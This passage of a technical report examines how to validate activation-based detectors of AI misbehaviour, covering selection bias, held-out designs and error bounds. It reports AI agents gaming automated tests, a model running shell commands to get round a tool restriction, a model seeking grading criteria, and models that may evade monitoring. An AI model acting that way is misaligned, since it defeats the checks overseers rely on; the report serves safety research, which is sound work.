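Suppose the search leaves 20 finalists, each with a true AUROC of 0.80, and the team compares them on 50 bad and 50 harmless held-out transcripts. Because of the winner's curse, the top score will be about 0.88 if the errors in the measured AUROCs are independent. Those errors are probably correlated, since all 20 finalists score the same transcripts, and with a correlation of 0.5 the top score would be about 0.86. Picking the winner this way is a second, smaller search, so the team needs a third set of transcripts to measure the winner's AUROC.

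A correction for 20 trials would cover this case because the team fixed the finalists before looking. Candidates that the team thinks of after seeing earlier results are harder to correct for. Harvey and Liu describe a researcher who revises a strategy after it fails its out-of-sample test, then tries again. The second test is no longer out of sample, but outsiders can't easily tell.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) bounds the error when k candidates are tested on the same n examples. If the candidates are fixed in advance, the possible error grows like √(log k / n). If each candidate can depend on earlier results, the worst case grows like √(k / n), so the guarantee is worthless once k reaches n. For 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, these come to 0.07 and 0.32, ignoring constants. The worst case requires someone to combine earlier results to exploit the test set,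 which few teams would do on purpose.

### Five ways to hold out transcripts

The weakest design is a random split of transcripts, which protects only against chance patterns in individual transcripts. In the earlier example with ten entirely bad and ten entirely harmless scenarios, a large search found about four perfect detectors by chance. A random split puts runs of all 20 scenarios in both halves, so those useless detectors would also be perfect on the held-out half.

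Splitting the data by scenario fixes this. Suppose the team searches for features using five bad and five harmless scenarios, then tests on another five of each. A useless feature that separates the first ten perfectly has only a 1 in 252 chance of separating the second ten perfectly. But this split doesn't rule out features that respond to something else all the bad scenarios share, such as a missing tool or the style of the pipeline that wrote them.

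Leaving out a whole dataset, or a whole type of misbehaviour, protects against quirks of that kind. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) built classifiers for malicious prompts from SAE features and compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight in a classifier trained without one of the datasets. A feature that keeps its weight probably tracks real attacks, while one whose weight collapses or changes sign is a shortcut, such as a feature for email formatting that identifies the dataset of emails. Other shortcuts are active on malicious and harmless prompts alike, and predict the label only because of the particular mix of datasets. The check can give false alarms when features overlap, because leaving out a dataset may shift weight between two features for the same concept.

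When bad transcripts are scarce, a team may prefer cross-validation, which divides the data into, say, five folds and tests on each after choosing a detector on the other four. This works only if the team repeats the entire search each time. *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns about this in tests that predict disease from many molecular measurements. If researchers pick the most promising measurements using all their samples and only then cross-validate, they can get perfect results even when the labels are random. The same happens to a lesser degree with single features. Suppose a team has 100 examples of each kind and uses all the data to pick the best of 32,768 useless features. If it then averages that feature's AUROC over five folds, the result is about 0.67. If it instead repeats the search inside each training set, the average is about 0.50.

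The bias can be much smaller. In *Smoking-Stratified Signal Decomposition and Feature Selection for Never-Smoker Cancer Classification*, repeating the selection inside each fold lowered the AUROC of a panel of 19 blood chemicals only from 0.910 to 0.901. The researchers call this bias small, but a baseline without any selection had an AUROC of 0.895, so more than half of the panel's apparent advantage of 0.015 came from the bias.

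Repeating the search in each fold measures how well the search procedure works rather than how well one particular detector works, since each fold may pick a different feature. In the cancer study, 11 of the 19 chemicals were selected in all five folds. If the five folds pick five unrelated features, the average score doesn't describe any detector a team could deploy. The folds can also consist of whole scenarios or datasets, which adds the protection of splitting the data that way.

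The strongest design is a sealed test set that the team opens only once, after fixing the feature, layer, pooling rule and threshold. Preferably, the set includes datasets and types of misbehaviour absent from the search. A sealed set also guards against choices that software cannot repeat inside a cross-validation fold, such as relabelling borderline transcripts after seeing the scores.

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) object that holding out data ignores the number of strategies a researcher tried. This criticism is fair when researchers have reused the held-out data or already know what it contains, as they do with market history. But a team that tests one detector once on a sealed set doesn't need to correct for earlier trials.

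Their objection about small samples is stronger, because holding out data weakens the search. Suppose a library of 32,768 features contains one real feature, with a true AUROC of 0.75. If a team searches all of its 100 bad and 100 harmless transcripts, that feature ranks first about 99% of the time. If the team searches only half of them, it ranks first about 60% of the time. As a compromise, Harvey and Liu tentatively propose applying a lenient cutoff to the first part of the data, testing the features that pass on the rest, and keeping those that also pass a multiple-testing correction on all the data. A safety team can often avoid weakening the search by generating new transcripts for the test.

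### A monitor for reward hacking

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a detector from SAE features and tested it with one of the weaker splits. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions from the Stanford Alpaca dataset and the other on examples of gaming an evaluation from the School of Reward Hacks dataset. They trained SAEs on the last four layers of each model, then trained linear classifiers to tell which version produced an activation. The detector averages the classifiers' probabilities over an answer and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

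Wilhelm and colleagues used separate portions of the data to train the SAEs, train the classifiers and evaluate the monitor. They also tested the monitor on new models trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacks. The data was split by prompt, but the monitor wasn't tested on a new type of misbehaviour, because every reward hack came from the same dataset. Both versions answered identical prompts, so the monitor can't have relied on differences between them. It may still have learned to recognise the style of School of Reward Hacks answers. A stronger test would use a model that learned reward hacking from another source, and Wilhelm and colleagues list the single benchmark as a limitation.

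They compared the monitor's decisions with labels from the language model GPT-4o and reported F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of flags that are correct. On the mixed versions, F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the answers GPT-4o labelled as hacks. If GPT-4o labelled 90% of them as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.95.

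### The probability of backtest overfitting

A single split can mislead by bad luck, so Bailey and colleagues use many. They define the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) as the chance that the best candidate on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half. They estimate it as follows:

1. Score every candidate and cut the data into an even number of blocks.
2. Take half of the blocks and find the candidate that does best on them.
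3. Rank all the candidates on the remaining blocks and record where that winner comes.
4. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. Four blocks give 6 choices and sixteen give 12,870.
5. Report the share of choices in which the winner ranked below the median.

They designed the method for trading strategies but allow any performance measure that works on part of the data, which includes AUROC. Take five features and four blocks of transcripts. Each block contains bad and harmless transcripts from its own scenarios, and these invented numbers are the AUROCs:

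| Feature | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

A feature's score on two blocks is the average of its two AUROCs.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Score there | Score on the other two | Rank on the other two |
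|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Feature 2 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 5th |
| A and C | Feature 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 2nd |
| A and D | Feature 2 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 5th |
| B and C | Feature 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 2nd |
| B and D | Feature 3 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 5th |
| C and D | Feature 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 2nd |

The winner falls below the median in three of the six cases, so the PBO is 50%. Features 2 and 3 each won because of one lucky block. Over all four blocks, feature 1 averages 0.74 and no other feature reaches 0.65, so a team that used all the data would choose correctly. The PBO describes a choice made with half the data, and here it overstates the risk of a choice made with all of it.

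Pure noise should also produce a PBO of 50%, since the winner on one half of the data is then equally likely to land above or below the median on the other. Bailey and colleagues report a PBO near 100% for 100 worthless simulated strategies because they shifted each series to average exactly zero over the full period, so any strategy ahead in one half had to be behind in the other. Their 8,800 trading rules on a random walk had a PBO of 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the PBO fell to 13%.

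For a feature library, a low probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is weak evidence that the winning feature is a good detector. The median feature in a large library is useless, so the winner only has to beat an AUROC of about 0.5 on the other half of the data. A feature that scores 0.90 on one half and 0.60 on the other counts as a success. The team should therefore also report the winners' average score on the other half. A high PBO can be just as misleading. If all 20 finalists have a true AUROC of 0.80, the PBO is about 50%, even though any of them would be an acceptable choice.

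A haircut needs only one feature's score, the number of examples and the number of trials, while the PBO needs every candidate's score on every block. The PBO measures the whole selection process by how the winners rank. Harvey and Liu point out that if every factor in a group is real, the weakest can still be significant after a multiple-testing correction, but it would rarely do well under the PBO because the others outrank it.

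Bailey and colleagues warn that leaving failed trials out of the calculation makes overfitting look less likely than it is. They also warn against using the PBO to guide a search, because the search would then overfit to the PBO.

### A held-out set that answers more than once

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to use a held-out set repeatedly. The team never sees the set and sends each query, such as a detector's recall, to a program called Thresholdout, which computes the result on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training result, so the team learns only that the held-out result is close to it. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out result with random noise added. After a fixed number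 of these noisy results, the program stops responding to all queries.

One experiment demonstrated the problem using 10,000 training and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label assigned by coin toss. An analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, combined the strongest 500 into a classifier, and tested it on the same held-out set. The measured accuracy was over 63%, though the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points.

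The guarantee requires a lot of held-out data. Suppose a team wants to ask 1,000 questions, each answered to within 0.05, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. With the constants in the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, the team would need about 70 million held-out examples, compared with about 2,100 if it had fixed all the questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use and chose much looser settings in their experiment, but the guarantee has not been proved for those settings.

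*The Generic Holdout* (2018) also objects that the budget runs out quickly when most hypotheses are bad. In a search over a feature library, most of the top scores may be due to luck, so nearly every question would use up budget. The paper proposes releasing only yes-or-no answers.

Dwork and colleagues also give a simple way to correct for such answers. Ten yes-or-no answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so they can lead a team to at most 1,024 different detectors. The team can treat its next test as the best of 1,024 trials and apply the Bonferroni correction. With 100 examples of each kind, this raises the AUROC needed to pass at the 5% level from 0.57 to 0.66. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) also treats reuse as multiple testing, and offers less conservative corrections for small test sets.

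### Watching a test while it runs

A team can also snoop by checking results as they come in and stopping when they look good. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) addresses this problem for claims about interventions, such as how much of a model's behaviour returns when researchers restore certain internal components. Asiaee treats each result as the average of a score between 0 and 1 and computes a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The team can then check the results as often as it likes and stop at any time.

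A simple version allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the n-th observation, and these probabilities add up to the overall limit δ. After 1,000 observations, the 95% interval is ±0.095, compared with ±0.043 for an ordinary interval of the same type at a sample size fixed in advance. A more complex version adapts to the spread of the results and needs far fewer observations. In one test, it needed 64 runs instead of 1,141 to establish that a simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time.

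Evaluators can also focus on cases likely to cause failures. They can draw some cases from the original distribution and some from a distribution aimed at failures, then weight each case so that the average still describes the original distribution. This helped Asiaee find failures but roughly doubled the number of runs needed to certify a network that was already accurate.

Asiaee does not test detectors, but recall and false positive rates are also averages of 0s and 1s, so the same intervals would apply. A team could stop labelling harmless transcripts once the upper limit on the false positive rate was low enough. Each interval covers only one claim, fixed in advance. For someone who picks the best of K components, Asiaee suggests allowing each an error probability of δ/K, which is Bonferroni's correction again. The intervals also apply only to the stated distribution. The simplified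 network agreed with the original 99% of the time under mild interventions but only 69% under severe ones.

### Planting signals to measure what a search misses

All these tests guard against false detectors. To find out how many real detectors it rejects, a team needs cases where it already knows which ones are real. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, by Tianlun Zheng, creates such cases for trading strategies. Zheng added a real return to five of the 40 candidates in each simulated run. An admission gate then applied four criteria, including a deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 0.95 and a profit in at least three of four sub-periods, and adopted the best candidate that passed, if any. Zheng ran 400 simulations at each signal strength.

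| Average t-statistic of the real signals | Search alone: false choices | Gate: runs with an adoption | Gate: false share of adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1% | 60.3% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a t-statistic of 1.44, taking the best performer found a real signal in 76% of runs, while the gate found one in under 5%. The gate made no false choices at that level, but it rejected nearly everything. At 2.87, taking the best performer almost never produced a false choice, yet the gate still adopted nothing in 40% of runs.

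A strict gate could reduce the number of false choices just by adopting less often. To check this, Zheng compared it with a control that accepted the search's best performer at random, at the same overall rate as the gate. At 1.44, 20% of the control's adoptions were false, compared with none of the gate's 19 or so, so the gate did help separate true choices from false ones. The evidence is much weaker at 0.72, where the gate adopted something in only about seven runs and 40% of those choices were false. Zheng nevertheless writes that the gate eliminates false discoveries when signals are weak. All of the control's adoptions at 0.72 were false, but its expected false share is 59%, the same as for the search alone, because it accepts the search's choices at random. With so few runs, the gate's lower share could easily be chance.

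A design error in the gate mattered more than its strictness. In a version using real market data, Zheng first applied the criteria to total returns. The market's movements were about three times as large as each strategy's own, and the gate rejected every real signal, even at a t-statistic of 4.0. After Zheng subtracted the market return, the gate found a real signal in 98% of runs at that strength. Without the planted signals, the first result would have looked like a lack of good strategies.

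Something similar could happen to detectors. Suppose misbehaviour raises a feature's score by one standard deviation within a scenario, but the standard deviation of average scores between scenarios is three times as large. The AUROC is 0.76 within a scenario but 0.59 across pooled transcripts, which is below the 0.67 expected from the best of 32,768 useless features. Subtracting each scenario's average would recover the signal if every scenario contains transcripts with and without misbehaviour. The detector would need a similar baseline for each task it is used on. Without one, 0.59 is the more realistic score.

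A safety team can plant signals in two ways. The easier one tests only the statistics. The team shuffles the labels, raises one feature's scores on the transcripts now labelled bad until its AUROC has a known value, runs its usual procedure, and repeats all of this many times. For Bonferroni's correction with 32,768 features and 100 independent examples of each kind, the results should be close to a direct calculation, which shows the correction missing about 85% of features with a true AUROC of 0.65, 40% of those at 0.70 and almost none at 0.80. The simulation is more useful when the procedure has several steps that make a direct calculation hard.

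The other way is to plant the behaviour itself:

1. Train copies of the model to misbehave in known ways, such as deleting a failing test, with some copies doing it often and others rarely.
2. Train further copies on similar but harmless data.
3. Give the transcripts from each copy to people who don't know what it learned, with the usual labels, and have them run the full search.
4. Score whatever detector they choose on new transcripts from the same copy.
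5. Report how often they found a working detector when there was something to find, and how often they adopted one when there wasn't.

This also tests whether the library contains a suitable feature, which the method that takes less work assumes. If the search succeeds for 14 of 20 planted behaviours, the miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 52%. The miss rate for natural misbehaviour may be higher, because behaviours that are trained in deliberately could leave a stronger trace in the model than those that arise by accident. Wilhelm and colleagues' mixed versions are planted behaviours of graded strength, and the monitor's average score rose with the share of reward hacks. But they built the monitor from the two extreme versions, so the experiment measures how well one detector carries over to the mixed versions, not how often a search would find a detector.

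### Preregistration and a log of trials

Outsiders can't tell from a score whether a team used its test set once or ten times. Preregistration, a dated plan that the team files before it sees the results, makes this easier to check. For a detector, the plan would define the misbehaviour, set the rules for labelling and excluding transcripts, describe the search, and state the score that counts as success. The team can still explore beyond the plan, but it must present anything it finds that way as a hypothesis to test on new data. Preregistration doesn't ensure that the plan is good or that the test transcripts are realistic.

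A log of trials also captures work that the team didn't plan in advance. Software can automatically record each search's features, layers, pooling rules, data version and scores. The team can then use the number of trials to calculate a haircut and the full set of scores to calculate the PBO. The log should also include every use of the test set, even runs that crashed or that the team regarded as practice. If a separate group holds the test set and keeps that part of the log, readers don't have to rely on the team's memory of how often it used the test set.

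## The evidence a deployed detector should meet

A sealed test set and a full log of trials help keep luck from inflating a detector's score, but they don't protect against wrong labels. If half of the transcripts labelled "deceptive" contain no deception, a detector can match the labels perfectly on new data and still flag transcripts that contain no deception. A team therefore has to check the labels first, then measure error rates at the threshold it will use. How precisely it must know those rates depends on what happens after the detector flags a transcript.

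### Why deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Whether a false statement qualifies depends on what the model believes and wants, which is hard to establish.

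The statement may be a conditioned response. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without considering what the predator believes, while a poker player bluffs because of the effect on the other player. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. A model trained to summarise loan applications is harder to classify. Its rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

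The model may also be playing a role. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a vault is secure after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also included stage directions about its ramrod posture, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether MASK prompts were likely to occur in real use, most rated them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models more likely to judge prompts implausible.

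Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept this identity under ordinary questioning, whereas it almost always dropped a MASK persona when told to stop role-playing. "I am Qwen" is false, but Gemini may not have been lying. Labelling the statement a lie in a benchmark lowers the recall of a detector that correctly does not flag it, and raises the recall of one that flags any unusual persona.

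Even a simple labelling rule can produce a wrong label. In one MASK scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know about them. The model answered that they did, but invented the detail that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labelled the answer honest because it checks only what the answer says about whether the staff know.

### Workarounds and what they leave open

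Smith and colleagues assess five ways round the problem. They consider them valuable, but not enough on their own.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect any statement the model believes to be false | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers still have to establish the belief and decide whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is nearly unambiguous | Deception without a written plan gets the label "honest" |
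| Fine-tune a model to hold a known belief or to lie | Researchers can produce more lies, and better hidden ones | The belief may not take hold, and the lying may be a reflex |
| Study agents doing realistic tasks | An agent's actions can contradict its words | The behaviour often has several other explanations |
| Train on simple deception and hope that the detector generalises | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception |

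They argue that nobody can currently show that a detector works on strategic deception, but they do not predict that detectors will fail on it. The same limit applies to the sabotage tests of Hollinsworth and colleagues, where the agents had instructions to sabotage. The high scores in those tests are evidence about instructed sabotage, and perhaps about more than that.

A team can still show that a detector finds a behaviour that people can check. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 transcripts in which an agent got past a task's automatic tests without solving the task as intended. In 2,243 of them, the solution contained no real logic. People can check that label without a theory of the agent's motives. A language model assigned the labels, with some manual checks, so a few are probably wrong.

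These transcripts would still need care as test data for a detector that reads activations, because the agents had instructions to look for ways round the tests, while the 2,352 ordinary solutions came from runs meant to be non-adversarial. A feature that responds only to the instructions could separate the two groups perfectly. A better comparison would use the 1,216 transcripts in which an agent had the same instructions but solved the task properly, although 1,027 of these come from a single model.

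Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If the model with the detector wins clearly more than half of the games, the detector provides useful information. The researchers would have to vary the game, because a detector might just recognise which role a player has.

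### What a flag is worth

Suppose the labels are sound and the team wants to run its detector on a million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The share of flags that are correct is calculated the same way as the share of findings that are real, with recall in place of power and the false positive rate in place of the p-value cutoff. With 60% recall, the detector flags 60 of the bad transcripts, and the number of good transcripts it flags depends on the false positive rate.

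| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 38% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 86% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, raising recall to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct only from 6% to 9%. When misbehaviour is this rare, reducing false alarms improves that share much more than catching additional cases does.

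A detector can still be useful when only 6% of the transcripts it flags are bad. A reviewer who reads every flagged transcript finds a bad one in about every 18, compared with one in 10,000 when reading at random. But if the system automatically ended every flagged session, it would interrupt about 17 harmless sessions for every bad one.

### Bounds from small samples

A team can only estimate its detector's error rates, and a perfect result on a small sample is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless transcripts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. No false alarms in 3,000 transcripts therefore supports a rate below about 0.1%, and a bound of 0.01% requires 30,000 transcripts with no false alarms. A single false alarm in 3,000 transcripts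 raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.16%.

The same calculation works for recall. If a detector flags 20 out of 20 bad transcripts, its recall is probably above 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. If it misses two of the 20, the bound falls to 72%.

These bounds are also weaker when the runs repeat a few scenarios. If the 3,000 runs came from 60 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario always gave the same result, the bound would be about 5%.

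Harmless transcripts are easy to find, so a team can measure a detector's false positive rate on ordinary traffic. If 100 transcripts per million are bad, a random sample of 3,000 will usually contain none, and people need to read only the ones the detector flags. Measuring recall this way is impractical. In the same traffic, a detector with 60% recall misses 40 bad transcripts per million, so a reviewer would have to read about 25,000 unflagged transcripts to find one. The team therefore has to estimate recall mostly from planted or deliberately provoked cases, which may be easier to detect than natural ones.

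### Error rates on different kinds of traffic

A tight bound on the false-positive rate for one kind of transcript is weak evidence about the rate for another. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that uses a model's activations at every token to detect help with cyberattacks. They set its thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. With those thresholds unchanged, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test set and 5.7% of 750 harmless cybersecurity questions, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

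At a stricter setting, the probe flagged three of the coding sessions, while three monitors that read the text flagged none. For zero flags, Alfano and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.12% on the flag rate. This is higher than the one-sided bound of about 3/3,217, or 0.09%, because they use a two-sided interval. For three flags, the one-sided bound is about 0.24%.

Recall varies even more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks. The selected probe missed 9% of short attack requests, 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, and 42% of attacks that another model had put into a story. An existing probe design missed 10% of the short attacks but 88% of attacks placed in very long prompts. Average recall over all these types would depend mostly on how many of each the test set contained.

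The labels limit how precisely a team can measure these rates. If 0.1% of the transcripts labelled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%. Excluding doubtful cases can inflate measured recall. Alfano and colleagues had a language model work through a series of policy questions about each part of a session, and excluded any part for which the possible answers led to different labels. This removed some of the most ambiguous parts, so recall on all harmful activity may be lower than the 93% they report.

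### Running many detectors at once

A haircut corrects for the number of features a team tried, but not for the number it keeps running. The 50 independent features in the earlier example, each flagging its top 1%, would together flag about 395,000 ordinary transcripts in a million. Even if they also caught all 100 bad ones, only about one in 4,000 flagged transcripts would be bad.

If the 50 features consisted of ten groups of five, and the features within each group always activated together, they would flag about 10% of ordinary transcripts instead of 39%. Since real features fall somewhere between these cases, the team should run the whole set on harmless transcripts and count how many get at least one flag.

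Stricter thresholds for each feature would reduce the total, but they are hard to set. To keep the combined rate at 0.1%, each of 50 independent features could flag only one harmless transcript in 50,000, and a calibration set of a few thousand is too small to locate that threshold. Alfano and colleagues instead set one threshold for users' requests and another for the model's responses, then moved both by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless validation sessions had a flag of either kind.

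Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) examines programs that compare incoming data with a reference set and send an alert when the two differ. In simulated 30-day periods, one common measure gave frequent false alarms when each batch had fewer than about 200 examples. The paper warns that engineers may then ignore the alerts or switch them off. If a team checks its detector for distribution shift daily, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%.

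### The costs of misses and false alarms

No single threshold suits every use, because false discoveries and misses do different amounts of harm. In *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, Harvey and Liu estimate both errors for investment strategies. They assume a certain share of strategies are real, keep the returns of the most promising ones, and set the average return of all the others to zero. They then resample the months many times and count the false discoveries and misses at each t-statistic cutoff.

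Harvey and Liu assume that 10% of 484 strategies are real, in which case a cutoff of 2.4 keeps the share of finds that are false at 5%. An investor who considers a false find five times as costly as a miss might accept five misses for each false find, which gives a cutoff of 2.6. If no strategies are real, a 5% error rate requires a cutoff of 3.2 for this set and 4.9 for a set of 18,113 mined strategies. Harvey and Liu say the earlier hurdle of 3.0 was never meant as a universal rule.

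The assumed share of real strategies matters a great deal, and the 10% assumed here fits the data poorly. About 18% of the 484 strategies pass the cutoff of 2.4. If only 10% are real, at least 44% of those that pass are false, rather than 5%. Either more than 10% are real or an unusually large number in this sample passed by luck. A safety team that guesses how many of its features are real should compare that guess with the share that pass its cutoff.

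Harvey and Liu call their ratio of false finds to misses a heuristic. Accepting five misses for each false find makes the total costs of the two errors equal, but it doesn't necessarily minimise their sum. To do that, a team should keep lowering the threshold as long as the extra catches are worth more than the extra false alarms cost. Suppose a review costs $20 and a lower threshold adds 1,000 false alarms and five catches. Each extra catch then costs about $4,000, which may be worth paying to catch attempted sabotage but not a sloppy code change.

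Weights on error rates can be misleading about how much each individual error counts. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. Because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, one false alarm changes the false-positive rate far less than one missed attack changes the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a missed attack would count about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm under these weights.

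### Three levels of evidence

The finance and interpretability papers do not set out evidence requirements for feature detectors, so the three-level scheme below is this report's own synthesis. The level depends on how the team uses a flag or the absence of one.

| | Exploring | Sending cases to human review | Acting automatically, or citing silence as evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial count | A rough count, with a haircut or shuffled labels | A full log of the search | A full log, and a sealed test set that the team opens once |
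| Held-out settings | Not required | New scenarios of the same kind | Also new types of misbehaviour, new data sources and recent real traffic |
| Error bounds | Not required | An upper bound on total flags and a rough estimate of recall | An upper bound on false positives for each kind of traffic and a lower bound on recall for each kind of misbehaviour |
| Plain probe and text-reading monitor | Optional, though a plain probe is a cheap check | A count of the cases that only the new detector finds | A comparison at the chosen threshold, separately and combined |
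| After a model update | Treat old results as hypotheses | Recheck the number of flags immediately and recall soon after | Repeat the full test before relying on the detector again |

During exploration, a false lead wastes some research time. The team can look at whatever it likes, as long as it calls the result a hypothesis. At the review level, a person reads the transcript before anything happens, so the main risks are lost time and missed cases. The third level has the strictest requirements because nobody checks the detector's result before it has consequences.

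Treating a detector's silence as evidence of safety requires a low rate of missed attacks. A system that ends sessions automatically needs a tight bound on false positives instead, and may be worth having even if it misses most attacks. It also needs to be tested against people who are trying to evade it. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model, the probe reduced the estimated share of attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.3% to 0.6%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed.

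To treat a lack of detections as evidence of safety, a team needs a lower bound on the detector's recall. If a detector has recall r and finds no confirmed cases in N independent transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is about 3/(rN). For one million transcripts and 60% recall, that is five per million. If recall for some type of misbehaviour could be zero, finding no cases sets no limit on the rate of that type, however many transcripts the team checks.

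Small tests can also miss behaviour that is merely rare. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs on average, a test of 3,000 runs has a 74% chance of missing it. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could deliberately act rarely by asking it to take a certain action in 1% of attempts. The model took the action in 18 of 4,000 attempts when given a suggested method for making random choices, but never when it had neither such a method nor another source of random numbers.

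### Comparison with simpler monitors

A feature detector should be compared with an ordinary probe, because such probes have often matched or beaten features on new data. It should also be compared with a text-reading monitor, because much misbehaviour is visible in what an agent writes and does. The new detector's value depends on how many cases it catches that the others miss. If it finds 60 bad transcripts and a text monitor finds 70, but 55 are found by both, the new detector adds only five.

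The team should make the comparison at its chosen threshold, since detectors with similar AUROCs can differ greatly there. Bercovich and colleagues had a language model judge their transcripts of gamed tests, first with the agents' reasoning and then with all commentary removed. The AUROC fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, but recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from 82% to 44%. The ordinary solutions had the same average score both times, which suggests that only the gamed transcripts were stripped. Part of the drop could therefore come from comparing stripped transcripts with complete ones.

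Even a careful comparison can give one detector an advantage. In Alfano and colleagues' main test, their probe found 93% of the harmful parts of sessions, compared with 73% for a text monitor built on the large model Kimi K3. But the probe was trained on labels made by the same procedure as the test labels, while Kimi K3 received only a written policy. On isolated cybersecurity requests, the text monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates. The probe beat simpler probes mainly at locating harm within a session, and was about as good as the best of them at recognising which sessions contained any.

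### The Mythos Preview pipeline by this standard

Anthropic used its feature pipeline for Claude Mythos Preview to find transcripts for people to read, so the pipeline belongs at the second level. Human review makes up for much of what the features lack. It removes false alarms and reduces the dependence on feature labels, because a reviewer can see what the model did. In one flagged episode, the model could not finish a browser task with its tools, so it opened the application finder and used it to run shell commands. A reviewer can tell from those commands that the model got round a restriction, whatever the feature that flagged the episode was called.

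Reviewers cannot catch cases that no feature flagged, or that automated clustering and filtering discarded before review. They may also read an ambiguous transcript less charitably if they see a label such as "strategic manipulation". A team could check for this by hiding the labels and mixing in some unflagged transcripts.

The published account does not meet the second level. It omits feature counts, recall, a false positive rate for the whole pipeline, and a comparison with a plain probe or a text-reading monitor. In some of the examples, the simpler method might have done as well. In the episode flagged for strategic manipulation, for instance, the model searched the file system for grading criteria, which a monitor that read its commands could have detected. Anthropic trained the SAE on one snapshot of a model that was still changing, and does not say whether it updated the calibration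 set during training.

Anthropic claims only that this kind of monitoring can be useful, and a few real finds are enough to support that, so these gaps matter little. They would matter a great deal if Anthropic cited a lack of flags as evidence that training had produced no deception.

In a September system card, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 "did not find any instances" of sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. In the same summary, it described the model as among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Without the monitoring's recall for each of those three behaviours, readers can't tell how reassuring the lack of findings is.

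### The case for weak detectors

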